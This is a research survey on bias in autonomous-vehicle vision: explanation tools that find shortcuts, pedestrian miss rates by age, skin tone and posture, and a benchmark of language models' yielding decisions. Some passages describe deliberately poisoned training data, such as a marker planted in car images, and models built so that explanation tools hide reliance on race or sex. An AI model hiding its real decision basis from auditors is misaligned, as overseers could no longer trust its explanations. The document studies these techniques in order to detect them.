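Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, planted a bias in an object detector by placing a marker at the centre of every car in its training images. The images came from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. Hogan trained one detector on the marked images and a control detector on the originals, both using YOLOv5, a common design. The biased detector reached the lower training error, so a developer comparing only the training curves would have preferred it. Its error rose on unmarked validation images, which confirmed that it had learned to depend on the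 marker.

Hogan's explanation tool cuts the area around one detected object into patches of similar colour. It paints over a random selection of patches with the image's average colour, runs the detector again, and measures how closely the new detection matches the original in position, class and confidence. After many rounds, it fits a linear model to these measurements to estimate each patch's Shapley value. These are baseline Shapley values, with the average colour as the baseline, so almost all the images the tool gives the detector are impossible inputs.

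The explanation tool still found the marker. On one marked car, the marker had a strongly positive score for the biased detector and a slightly negative one for the control. When Hogan removed the marker, the biased detector classified the same car as a van, and the heatmap for "car" highlighted the spot where the marker had been. When a bus had a marker, the detector classified it as a car, and the heatmap showed that the marker counted against "bus".

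Hogan then used a random tenth of the test images to see whether this held in general. The highest point of the heatmap fell on the marker for 92% of the marked cars. A stricter test compared the marker with the top-scoring patch and counted a hit only if their overlap was at least half of their combined area. The tool passed this test for 70% of medium and large cars, but for only 52% of those less than 27 pixels across. This drop matters for driving because distant pedestrians also occupy few pixels.

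The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks because the marker was always in the middle of the car. Hogan notes that heatmaps for detectors, especially YOLO designs, tend to peak at the centre of an object, which the detector needs in order to place its box. A heatmap that always peaked there would hit a centred marker whether or not the detector relied on it. The control detector's hit rate would show how much of the 92% is due to this tendency, but Hogan reports marker figures only for the biased detector. The example car, where the two detectors gave the marker opposite scores, suggests that the tool was responding to more than position. Putting the marker in a random place on each car would have been a better test.

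### When nobody has named the bias

Hogan knew what the marker looked like and had images that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know what happens without that knowledge. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

The experiments added three marks, one at a time, to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A text tag and a pattern of vertical stripes were easy to see, and the third mark was a slight blur of the background. They tested four kinds of gradient heatmap and two other tools. One of those two, TCAV, measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. The other lists the training images that most influenced an output.

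When the researchers used images that contained the mark, the heatmaps and TCAV picked up the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. The researchers then put themselves in the engineer's position by using only images without the mark. They compared the biased model's explanations with the control model's, reasoning that if the two looked alike, nothing would alert her to the bias. None of the tools conclusively revealed it. The comparison favored the tools, because the engineer would have had no control model.

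Heatmaps fail here because they can only highlight what is in the image, so a heatmap of an X-ray without a tag can't show that the model relies on tags. Likewise, an auditor with ten thousand daylight frames, none with snow, will not see a shortcut that a driving model uses only in snow.

Heatmaps could also make a model appear to rely on a mark when it did not, as Adebayo and colleagues found when they ran control models on marked images. So a highlighted tag is a reason to run the paste-and-watch check described above, but it does not prove that the model relies on the tag.

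The researchers also gave the tools to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, after seeing heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The researchers warned only one randomly chosen group about possible misleading marks. None of the tools helped the unwarned group detect the bias, and only TCAV helped the warned group, but only for the visible marks.

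Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps on images that contain the suspected mark, and for the class associated with that mark. This is sound advice, but an auditor can follow it only if she already suspects a particular mark.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful: according to its subtitle, some of these tools "may be effective" for unknown biases. It proposes a score for comparing all types of tool on such biases. Even if a tool scores well, people may not notice what it has picked up, as happened with the participants who had no warning.

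### Looking through many heatmaps at once

Since a single heatmap may show nothing wrong, some researchers have tried to find biases by processing heatmaps in bulk. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) began by testing whether heatmaps fall on a feature already known to be misleading. The test used a classifier that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people in its training data were women, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut.

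In each photograph, a segmentation program outlined the hair, which was the relevant feature, and the face, which stood for gender. The researchers kept the hottest part of each heatmap and measured its overlap with both outlines. In what they call bias-conflicted cases, such as women without blond hair, this part overlapped the face significantly more than the hair.

This is weaker evidence than a planted marker gives, because the outlines only roughly separate the two features. Long hair is also a sign of gender, so a heatmap confined to the hair would not show that the classifier ignores gender. Marani and colleagues also chose by eye how much of each heatmap to keep.

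Marani and colleagues then used the heatmaps with three existing programs that search for groups of images on which a classifier fails. They gave each program only the parts of each image that the heatmap had highlighted, and scored it by the share of its top ten images that belonged to the group it was supposed to find. On the celebrity photographs, the heatmaps raised this share modestly, from 87% to 90% for one program and from 64% to 70% for another, while the third already scored 100%. On a harder collection, the first program did poorly with or without the heatmaps, staying near 24%.

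Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. Ideally, one cluster contains images the model classified for a good reason, and another contains images it classified by a shortcut. In an easy demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red and everything else was white. The heatmaps for the zeros split cleanly into two clusters, one for zeros the model recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

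Their real test was much harder and used five image collections. In four of them, they controlled how strongly the shortcut was correlated with the class. In one, they added a watermark to pictures of faces and made it bold on 98% of the smiling people and faint on 98% of the others. Other shortcuts were the background brightness in synthetic pictures, gender in the blond-hair task, and the tint that distinguished one hospital's tissue slides from another's. Each of these collections had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the 98% watermark version, the training images included eight smiling people with a faint watermark and eight unsmiling people with a bold one.

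SpRAy had trouble with these small groups and with complex shortcuts. It did worst on gender, because a face shows gender through many small features and the heatmaps did not form clear clusters. For some collections, Delzer and Bender found usable clusters only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters. This agrees with what Adebayo and colleagues saw in individual heatmaps four years earlier, even though SpRAy was designed to find shortcuts.

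### Repairing the model

Finding a shortcut is useful mainly because a developer can then remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to remove one, and their setup also shows why it is hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a smile classifier relies only on the watermark. It will classify 98% of the validation images correctly but get every smiling person with a faint watermark wrong. The validation set has only two such people, so if a repaired model gets one of them right, its accuracy on the group rises from 0% to 50%, and the developer can't tell whether this is luck.

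The most consistently effective repair was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. An image generator realistically edits each picture so that the biased model changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If the generator has only made the watermark bolder and the person still isn't smiling, the picture goes into the training data labelled "not smiling". With enough of these pictures, the model can no longer rely on the watermark. The other methods all needed labels marking which images contained the shortcut, which a developer would have to write by hand or get from SpRAy.

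The comparison somewhat favours the winning method, because only that method had help from a teacher. The teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the shortcut, as a stand-in for a human expert. They also acknowledge that their rules probably disadvantaged one of the other methods, which normally needs extra data held back from training. A human teacher would have had to make 4,000 judgements, one for each of the four altered versions of 1,000 pictures. For a driving model, though, a person can judge whether the car should really have braked without knowing the shortcut in advance.

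### Scoring an explanation without an answer key

Outside these experiments, nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers need another way to score explanations. A common method for images is deletion, the test from the previous section that removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Hogan's heatmaps did fairly well on it. Removing the first 5% of pixels cut the match with the original detection by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. But real street scenes don't have holes in them, so the match may have dropped because the holes covered what the detector was using, or because its training images had no holes.

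Scores for explanations on tabular data have the same problem. One score measures how much the model's output changes when the features an explanation ranks highest are altered, and another does the same for the lowest-ranked features. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that these scores share the assumptions of the tools they evaluate. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by altering the input at random and fitting a linear model to the outputs. If a score alters the input in the same way and measures the same kind of error, LIME's explanation is the best possible one by definition. With different alterations, SHAP, the popular software for Shapley values, scores best.

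Their alternative, AXE, uses only real data and the model's outputs on it. Suppose a model predicted diabetes for a patient, and glucose level ranks highest in the explanation of that prediction. AXE finds the patients with the most similar glucose levels, ignoring all other features, and uses the model's outputs for them to guess its output for her. It repeats this for every patient, using the features ranked highest in that patient's own explanation. The score is the share of correct guesses.

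Rawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that takes two features and outputs 1 whenever the first is positive. The data forms four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The task is to explain the output at (2, 2).

- An explanation that names the first feature leads AXE to neighbours in the clusters around (2, 2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 for all of them, so AXE guesses correctly.
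- An explanation that names the second feature leads AXE to the clusters around (2, 2) and (−2, 2). Half of those outputs are 1 and half are 0, so AXE does no better than chance.

A score based on altering features works less well here. Moving the first feature from 2 to 1.5 doesn't change the model's output, so both explanations score zero when the alterations are small. Alterations large enough to move the feature past zero do distinguish the two explanations, but they often produce points in the empty space between clusters.

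The researchers then tested the scores on credit and criminal-justice models that decided by sex or race but caused LIME or SHAP to name a harmless feature instead. They wrote the competing explanations by hand. A score passed a test if it ranked the explanation that named the protected feature above those that named a harmless one. AXE passed all ten tests. The score that alters the top-ranked features failed three, and the one that alters the lowest-ranked features failed seven. This is strong evidence that AXE can pick the accurate explanation from a set, provided someone has included it.

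In their 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues apply the same results to a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well but may work differently internally. They want explanations to differ when two such models use different features on real data. They also object to scoring explanations against a fixed answer key, as some benchmarks do with the weights of a linear model. If the key includes only the order and sign of the features, a model with weights 0.7 and 0.3 has the same key as one with weights 0.5 and 0.3, even though the first depends more on its main feature.

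AXE ignores whether a feature counts for or against an output, so it can't resolve the earlier case in which tools gave conflicting directions for the effect of a patient's body-mass index. For that patient, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4, but these scores reflect only which features each tool ranked highest.

Safety audits face a more serious difficulty when two features always occur together. In the crosswalk example, every training scene had both a person and a crosswalk, or neither. AXE would find scenes with the same output whether an explanation picked out the person or the crosswalk, so both explanations would get a perfect score. This would happen whether the model brakes for people or for crosswalks. AXE was designed for data in tables, but a version for images would have the same problem with Hogan's marked training data, where every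 car had a marker and every marker was on a car. Separating the two features requires an input from outside the training data in which one appears without the other.

### Good scores and clear explanations

A tool can score well and still be of little use to the person reading its explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in their experiment with eight kinds of Shapley value, presented each explanation as a bar chart of the four features with the largest values, with short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

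The kind of Shapley value with the best deletion score replaces missing features with zeros. Participants found it the most confusing, and its odds of a "clear" rating were 0.57 times the average. The kind they found clearest draws each missing feature separately, which produces many impossible inputs. Its odds of a "clear" rating were 1.52 times the average, but its deletion score was ordinary. People may find it easier to think about one feature at a time, even when the resulting combinations are impossible.

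Two kinds of explanation besides conditional values also made people more confident without improving their decisions, raising the odds of higher confidence by about half. An error in the model's own score did predict a wrong decision. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and they were not reliably more accurate than the rest. Higher confidence without better decisions is worrying for an audit, because a reviewer who has seen an explanation may approve a faulty model with more conviction than one who hasn't.

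### Biases that nobody planted

A planted mark is close to the easiest bias for an explanation tool to find, because it is a single feature with sharp edges in a known place and correlates almost perfectly with the class. An auditor has little reason to trust a tool with subtler biases if it misses such a mark. Finding the mark shows that the tool can respond to a bias of that kind.

Real shortcuts are often less clear-cut than planted ones. Delzer and Bender's fifth collection, which they did not alter, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a model that used size alone would be right about 82% of the time. A trained model might use size for some images and cell layers for others, or combine the two. A heatmap would be hard to interpret here because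 a follicle's size and cell layers are visible in the same part of the image.

Some biases are not tied to any one part of an image. Marani and colleagues say that their method will not detect a shift in overall brightness caused by noise or a different camera, and Adebayo and colleagues had similar trouble with the blurred backgrounds. Low sun, rain and a change of camera supplier all affect the whole frame of a driving video, and a detector that depended on any of them could still produce heatmaps that look normal.

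When researchers haven't planted the cause themselves, even a clear hint from an explanation tool needs a second test. Hogan also applied the tool to street photographs taken from a small car. In one, the heatmap suggested that glare on a black saloon's rear window was lowering YOLOv5's confidence score for the saloon. This is plausible, but confirming it would require removing the glare and running the detector again.

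Missed pedestrians are the errors that matter most, but when a detector misses one, there is no detection to explain. Hogan's tool can still make a heatmap if the auditor draws a box around the person, but this requires someone to have already labelled the pedestrian.

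## Labelled street images: which pedestrians detectors miss

An auditor can measure which pedestrians a detector misses without using an explanation tool. She needs street photographs in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian and labelled each one by apparent group, such as child or adult. She runs the detector on the photographs and compares how often it misses each group. Studies of this kind have reported since 2019 that detectors miss children more often than adults. Their results on skin tone have been much less consistent, and the most widely reported one disappeared in a later version of the same paper.

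### Scoring a detector by group

A detector outputs boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Under the usual rule, it has found a pedestrian if one of its boxes overlaps the box drawn by hand around that pedestrian by more than 50%. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 50 pixels wide and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share a strip 40 pixels wide and together cover 60, so the overlap is 67% and the pedestrian counts as found. Some studies require 75% and would count this pedestrian as missed.

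Researchers call the difference between two groups' miss rates the equal opportunity difference. Another common measure, statistical parity, compares how often each group gets the favourable result, whether or not its members qualify for it. The two measures are equal here because every labelled person is a real pedestrian whom the detector should find. Researchers can't compare false alarms between groups in this way, because a false alarm, such as a box drawn around a lamp post, contains no pedestrian to assign to a group.

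Miss rates don't measure the detector's confidence, so Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) also compare the average confidence of correct detections between groups in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*. A detector might find two groups equally often, but with a confidence of 0.9 for one and 0.55 for the other. A car that ignored detections below 0.6 confidence would then react only to the first group. But the average covers only the people the detector found, so a detector can score better on a group by missing its hardest cases.

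A gap between two groups may also be luck. The usual check, the two-proportion z-test, divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' miss rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the miss rate of both groups together. A result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. The size of the smaller group has the most effect on how large a gap must be to count as significant. With 1,000 adults, 50 children and an overall miss rate of 20%, the bottom of the fraction is 5.8 percentage points, so the gap must be more than about 11 points. Adding another 9,000 adults would lower the 5.8 only to 5.7.

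### Skin tone and age in 2019

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested whether detectors find pedestrians of different skin tones equally well. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and divided pedestrians into lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how easily it burns. Because even the same labeller was inconsistent from one occasion to another on small images, they kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, about 70 wide by 143 tall. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people to test on.

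They ran eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and scored them by average precision, which drops when a detector misses people or raises false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the labelled box by at least 75% to count, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When 50% was enough, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. This suggests that the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box could give a car the wrong position for a person, but this is much less dangerous than missing the person entirely.

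Even the gap in box quality is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, which is more than the gap. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. A gap found by testing many models on the same 100 people may not hold for other people, though the authors took some reassurance from seeing it in many models and in the larger training set. At night the gap reversed, but that comparison included only 15 darker-skinned people.

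They also tried to reduce the gap by making errors on darker-skinned people count for more during training. Tripling the weight of those errors raised the strict score for darker-skinned people from 53.5% to 58.3%, nearly the 59.8% that lighter-skinned people had before. The score for lighter-skinned people also rose, to 63.4%, so most of the gap remained.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) examines 33 detection methods, most of which predate modern neural networks. Brandão labelled 589 pedestrians in a standard set of street photographs. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed a higher share of children than of adults, including all of the best 24. For those 24, the miss rate for children was on average about 1.4 times the rate for adults. The miss rate was slightly higher for women than for men, but the difference was not significant.

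Only 7% of the pedestrians, about 41, were children. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043 for age) used the methods as its sample and checked whether their miss rates differed consistently between the groups. All 33 methods were tested on the same children, so if those children happened to be bending or running more than most, they would have been harder for every method to detect. The result needed to be replicated with more children and newer detectors.

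### Eight detectors on four datasets

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tests eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Four recognise many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The paper went through several versions and appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

Two people independently labelled age and gender, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing blocking them from view. This gave 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from Wilson and colleagues and covered only BDD100K. The table gives the miss rates at 50% overlap.

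| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 5.21% | 3.80% |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 8.33% | 4.44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.91% | 3.30% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.21% | 3.04% |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 42.55% | 43.98% |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 61.38% | 64.77% |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 52.94% | 54.88% |
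| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 59.65% | 59.44% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults on every dataset, and 30 of those 32 comparisons were significant. For Faster R-CNN across all four datasets combined, z is about 21, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Women were missed 21.52% of the time and men 20.32%, but this difference was not significant.

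The table also shows why the gap is a poor target on its own. CSP has the smallest gap between adults and children, at 12.68 points, but it missed half the children. Faster R-CNN has a gap of 20.82 points but missed only about a quarter of them. A rule that limited only the gap would favour CSP, even though it misses more children. Brandão noticed the same conflict in 2019. The most accurate detector in his test had one of the largest gaps but found more of the children than the second most accurate.

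### How an average hides the children

Children are 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with age labels, or 2.9%. Faster R-CNN missed about 154 of these children and 1,023 of the 19,524 adults. Its overall miss rate was 5.9%, only 0.6 points above the rate for adults alone, although it missed children at five times the adult rate.

A low overall miss rate can hide a detector's failure to detect children. If Faster R-CNN had missed every child in the four datasets, its overall miss rate would still have been only 8.0%. By that measure it would have ranked above YOLOX, which found more than half of the children but had an overall miss rate of 13.5%.

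Comparing men with women also hides some failures, because it leaves out pedestrians with no gender label. About 4,000 pedestrians have an age label but no gender label, presumably because the labellers could not tell their gender. Faster R-CNN missed 4% of the people with a gender label and about 13% of those without one, assuming that everyone with a gender label also had an age label. The detector evidently also has trouble with people whom humans find hard to make out.

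### Night, rain and small numbers

Miss rates were much higher at night. The average for children rose from 41.25% by day to 63.20% at night, and the average for adults rose from 18.80% to 37.72%. The gap grew from 22.45 to 25.48 percentage points, and Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias against children worse.

Detectors' higher miss rate for children than for adults at night is well established, but there is little evidence that the gap is wider than by day. Every night-time miss rate for children in the paper is a multiple of 1/71, so the night images evidently contained only 71 children. With so few, a single detector's miss rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the gap grew by only 3. The conclusion also depends on the measure, because the ratio between the two miss rates fell from 2.2 by day to 1.7 at night.

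The evidence on women is stronger because the groups are larger. By day, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate. At night they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Darkness may not be the cause, since the day and night images show different people, who may have differed in clothing or distance from the camera.

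Li and colleagues also found that rain had only a minor effect on the gaps. The evidence for children is weak, because the rainy-day miss rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 children. The datasets contained too little fog and snow to test either.

### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of the paper, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. King's College London, the university of one of the researchers, publicised the figure in August 2023 in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). News sites covered the story, including The Next Web in *Autonomous vehicles worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* (2023). Biometric Update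 repeated the figure in *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* and added that it held in all the image datasets, although only one of the four had skin-tone labels. The OECD's AI incident monitor logged the story as a credible risk of harm, under the heading *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023).

In the later version, the average gap reverses to 0.44 points and is not significant. Three detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by two to four points.

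An early version and the later one both report dry-weather results separately, and comparing them shows where the gap had come from. The table gives the miss rate for light-skinned pedestrians first, then for dark-skinned pedestrians.

| Detector | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50%, 33.68% | 4.19%, 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77%, 33.16% | 6.56%, 3.81% |
| Average of the other six | 32.24%, 33.45% | 32.19%, 33.31% |
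| Average of all eight | 26.08%, 33.44% | 25.49%, 25.89% |

Almost the entire change is in the miss rates of YOLOX and RetinaNet for dark-skinned people, which fell from about a third to less than 4%. Those two detectors' miss rates for light-skinned people fell by only about two points, and the other six detectors barely changed. The early version had singled out one-stage detectors, the type that includes YOLOX and RetinaNet, as discriminating against dark-skinned pedestrians. The cause of the change can't be determined from these figures and could lie in the models, the settings, the images or an error in the original analysis.

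Six of the eight detectors showed almost no effect, but the average over all eight concealed this. Examining each detector separately in 2023 would have given good reason to rerun the other two before announcing a general finding.

The revision is less widely known than the original. *No, Waymos aren't racist*, a 2026 article in The Argument, traced a current claim that driverless cars are worse at seeing dark-skinned people to the 2023 preprint. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) misreports another result, citing Wilson and colleagues for a precision 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. The gap of 2.8 points was over all the images, and at night darker-skinned people had the higher score.

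The later result is evidence that these eight detectors show no large, general skin-tone gap for people nearby, but it doesn't prove that they treat skin tones equally. The 789 dark-skinned pedestrians all come from one dataset, and all had boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, so they were close to the camera. A gap that appeared only at a distance would not show up. Mistaken labels also tend to shrink a measured gap, because they mix the two groups together.

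### Whether a child's size excuses the gap

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. Detectors perform worse on small boxes, and the paper shows that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have smaller boxes than average. This is plausible, but the paper does not compare children with adults whose boxes are the same size, so its results don't show how much of the gap is due to size. Brandão suggests two other causes: children are scarce in the training images, partly because they are at school when researchers take pictures, and they bend, run and sit more than adults do.

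If size fully explained why the detector misses children more often, one could argue that it is bad at detecting small figures in general, including short or distant adults, rather than biased against children. An engineer needs to know this because the remedy would be a sharper camera or more training on small figures of any age, and extra close-up photographs of children would do little.

The gap between children and adults is not acceptable even if it arises because children appear smaller in the image. Suppose an adult 1.75 metres tall appears 100 pixels high to a camera 35 metres away. A child 1.1 metres tall appears only 63 pixels high at that distance and reaches 100 pixels at 22 metres, so comparing the two at equal box size means comparing a child at 22 metres with an adult at 35. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 13-metre difference in just under a second, and it needs that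 time to brake, whoever is in front of it. A pedestrian's height should not determine whether the car has that time, so the gap is an unwanted bias in the sense used here, whatever its cause.

A better objection to requiring equal miss rates is that no camera can capture a small figure as well as a large one, so a detector might meet the requirement only by getting worse at detecting adults. That is a reason to set a maximum miss rate for children at the car's stopping distance instead. This would also avoid the problem with CSP, whose gap was small because it missed so many adults.

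The labellers judged age by appearance, including height, so they may have labelled some short adults as children and some tall children as adults. Other groups have no labels at all. Li and colleagues name disability as an attribute that still needs labels, and until somebody adds them, none of these datasets can show how often a detector misses people in wheelchairs.

### Posture and hidden legs

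Khoshkdahan and colleagues avoided hand labels by using a dataset that already marks 17 joints, such as knees and elbows, on each pedestrian. A program worked out posture from the joints, for example classing someone as walking if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees or the legs were clearly apart. This gave them 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, nearly ten times as many as Li and colleagues had. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12.

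When only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25 were counted, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people who seemed to be walking. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with a bent elbow. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. The side-view result is the most worrying because a person crossing the road in front of a car is usually seen from the side.

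The detectors missed pedestrians with straight arms more often than those with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common in these images. If the training images had a similar mix, scarcity does not always explain which pedestrians are missed. King's College London had named the shortage of dark-skinned people in training data as a major cause of the skin-tone gap, but that gap has since disappeared while the shortage remains.

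With nearly 200,000 people, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap regardless of the number of people:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By Cohen's convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.16 for legs together and lower for arms and viewing angle. The same formula gives 0.43 for the difference between the average miss rates of children and adults in Li and colleagues' results. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but posture seems to matter much less than age.

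Hidden legs matter more than either. The miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, compared with 12 points for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 5 for an eye, ear or nose. A parked car hides the legs of someone stepping out from behind it, and it may hide almost everything but a child's head. Li and colleagues left out heavily obscured pedestrians, so their 43.89% does not cover children in that situation.

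The researchers checked for the effect of size by repeating every comparison on people more than 110 pixels tall. Each posture gap kept its direction and changed by less than 1.5 points. However, they looked at only one attribute at a time. If people who stand still are more often half hidden, for instance by other people at a crossing, then part of the gap for standing is due to their legs being hidden.

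The confidence threshold changed the results more than size did. YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of pedestrians when every box counted and 51.3% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. Its gap in miss rate between standing and walking people grew from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points. The developer chooses the threshold, and a low one finds more people but makes the car brake for things that are not there. An auditor should therefore test the detector at the threshold the car uses, and can learn little from a published gap that doesn't state its threshold.

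In the smaller YOLOv12-S, extra training on pedestrian images cut the penalty for a hidden left ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points at the 0.25 threshold. But the gap between side and back views widened from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate rose by three points.

### From research detectors to commercial cars

All of these tests used public research models. In the King's College London release, Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their systems have the same biases. The Argument objects that the tested systems are not the ones in a Waymo.

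The objection is right about the size of any gap. Even among the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, the miss rate for children ranged from 26% to 61%, and the detectors differed on which skin-tone group they missed more often. Results that vary this much between research detectors can't reliably predict the size of a gap in a commercial system with different training data. But all eight detectors missed children more often than adults, as did the best 24 of Brandão's, which use very different methods. The most likely cause is that children look smaller to any camera. A company that relies on cameras should assume its system also misses children more often until its own tests show otherwise.

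The Drive's *Racist Self-Driving Cars Concerns Are (Well-Intentioned) Clickbait*, a response to Wilson and colleagues, pointed out that most developers supplement cameras with radar and lidar, which cannot detect skin colour. This is a strong answer on skin tone, but only for cars with those sensors. It is weaker on age, because children are smaller targets for lidar too. Brandão warned that lidar datasets, like photograph datasets, could contain too few children.

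A car's camera also captures each pedestrian in many frames as the car approaches, but those frames aren't independent. Whatever hides a child in one frame, such as a dark coat or a parked van, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If a detector missed a child in 26% of frames, it would miss her in ten frames running about once in 700,000 approaches if the frames were independent, and about once in four if all ten gave the same result. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and still photographs aren't enough to narrow it down.

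According to the account that Pathiraja and colleagues quote, the software in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe detected her several times. It classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path for her each time. Detecting a pedestrian is therefore not always enough to protect her, and even a car that recognises her correctly must still decide whether to yield.

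## Matched inputs: changing one thing and watching the driving decision

An auditor can use a matched-input test to find out whether a model yields less often to some people than to others. The auditor takes one scene, changes one attribute of the pedestrian, such as her age, and runs the model on both versions. If the decision changes, the attribute must have caused it, because nothing else is different. If the auditor instead counted decisions in ordinary street photographs, differences in lighting, distance or traffic could also explain a gap.

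The method is older than AI. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates it with a hiring experiment by Moss-Racusin and colleagues. Each university faculty member received the same application for a laboratory manager job, under the name "John" or "Jennifer". The faculty were significantly more likely to favour John. Someone who read both versions would probably have guessed the purpose, but a model can process both without the first affecting its decision on the second. An auditor can therefore compare its decisions on two versions of the same scene.

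This reasoning holds only if the edit changes nothing except what the auditor meant to change, and if the edited attribute should not affect the decision. Either condition can fail in tests of autonomous vehicles.

### Yielding by human drivers

In a 2015 American study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, human drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians than for White ones, and the Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross. In other studies, a pedestrian's gender, age, eye contact and smile also affected whether drivers yielded.

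In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite these results as a reason to test the language models that some researchers now use to make driving decisions. These models learn from what people have written and photographed, so they may also learn people's prejudices. Unequal yielding is partly a safety problem, because people who wait a long time to cross grow impatient and take more risks.

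### The FairYield text test

Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield, which has one test for text-only models and another for models that also take images. For the text test, they picked 3,346 photographs from driving datasets in which a single labelled pedestrian was close to the car and about to cross. They confirmed this by checking that the person started crossing in the next frame. A vision-language model then described each photograph in up to five sentences. The researchers deleted any mention of gender and dropped descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

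The researchers then added information about the pedestrian to copies of each description, for example that the person was a woman, Indian or a wheelchair user. Using every label and every combination of a label with gender produced 185 versions of each scene, including some repeats. For each version, they took whichever answer the model rated more probable, "yes" or "no", as its decision on whether to stop.

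| Model | Median stop rate | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 92% with no gender mentioned, 61% for "female", 10% for "paralysed" |
| Llama-3.1 | Nearly 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Nearly 100% | 98% for "female", 97% for "male", lower with no gender mentioned |
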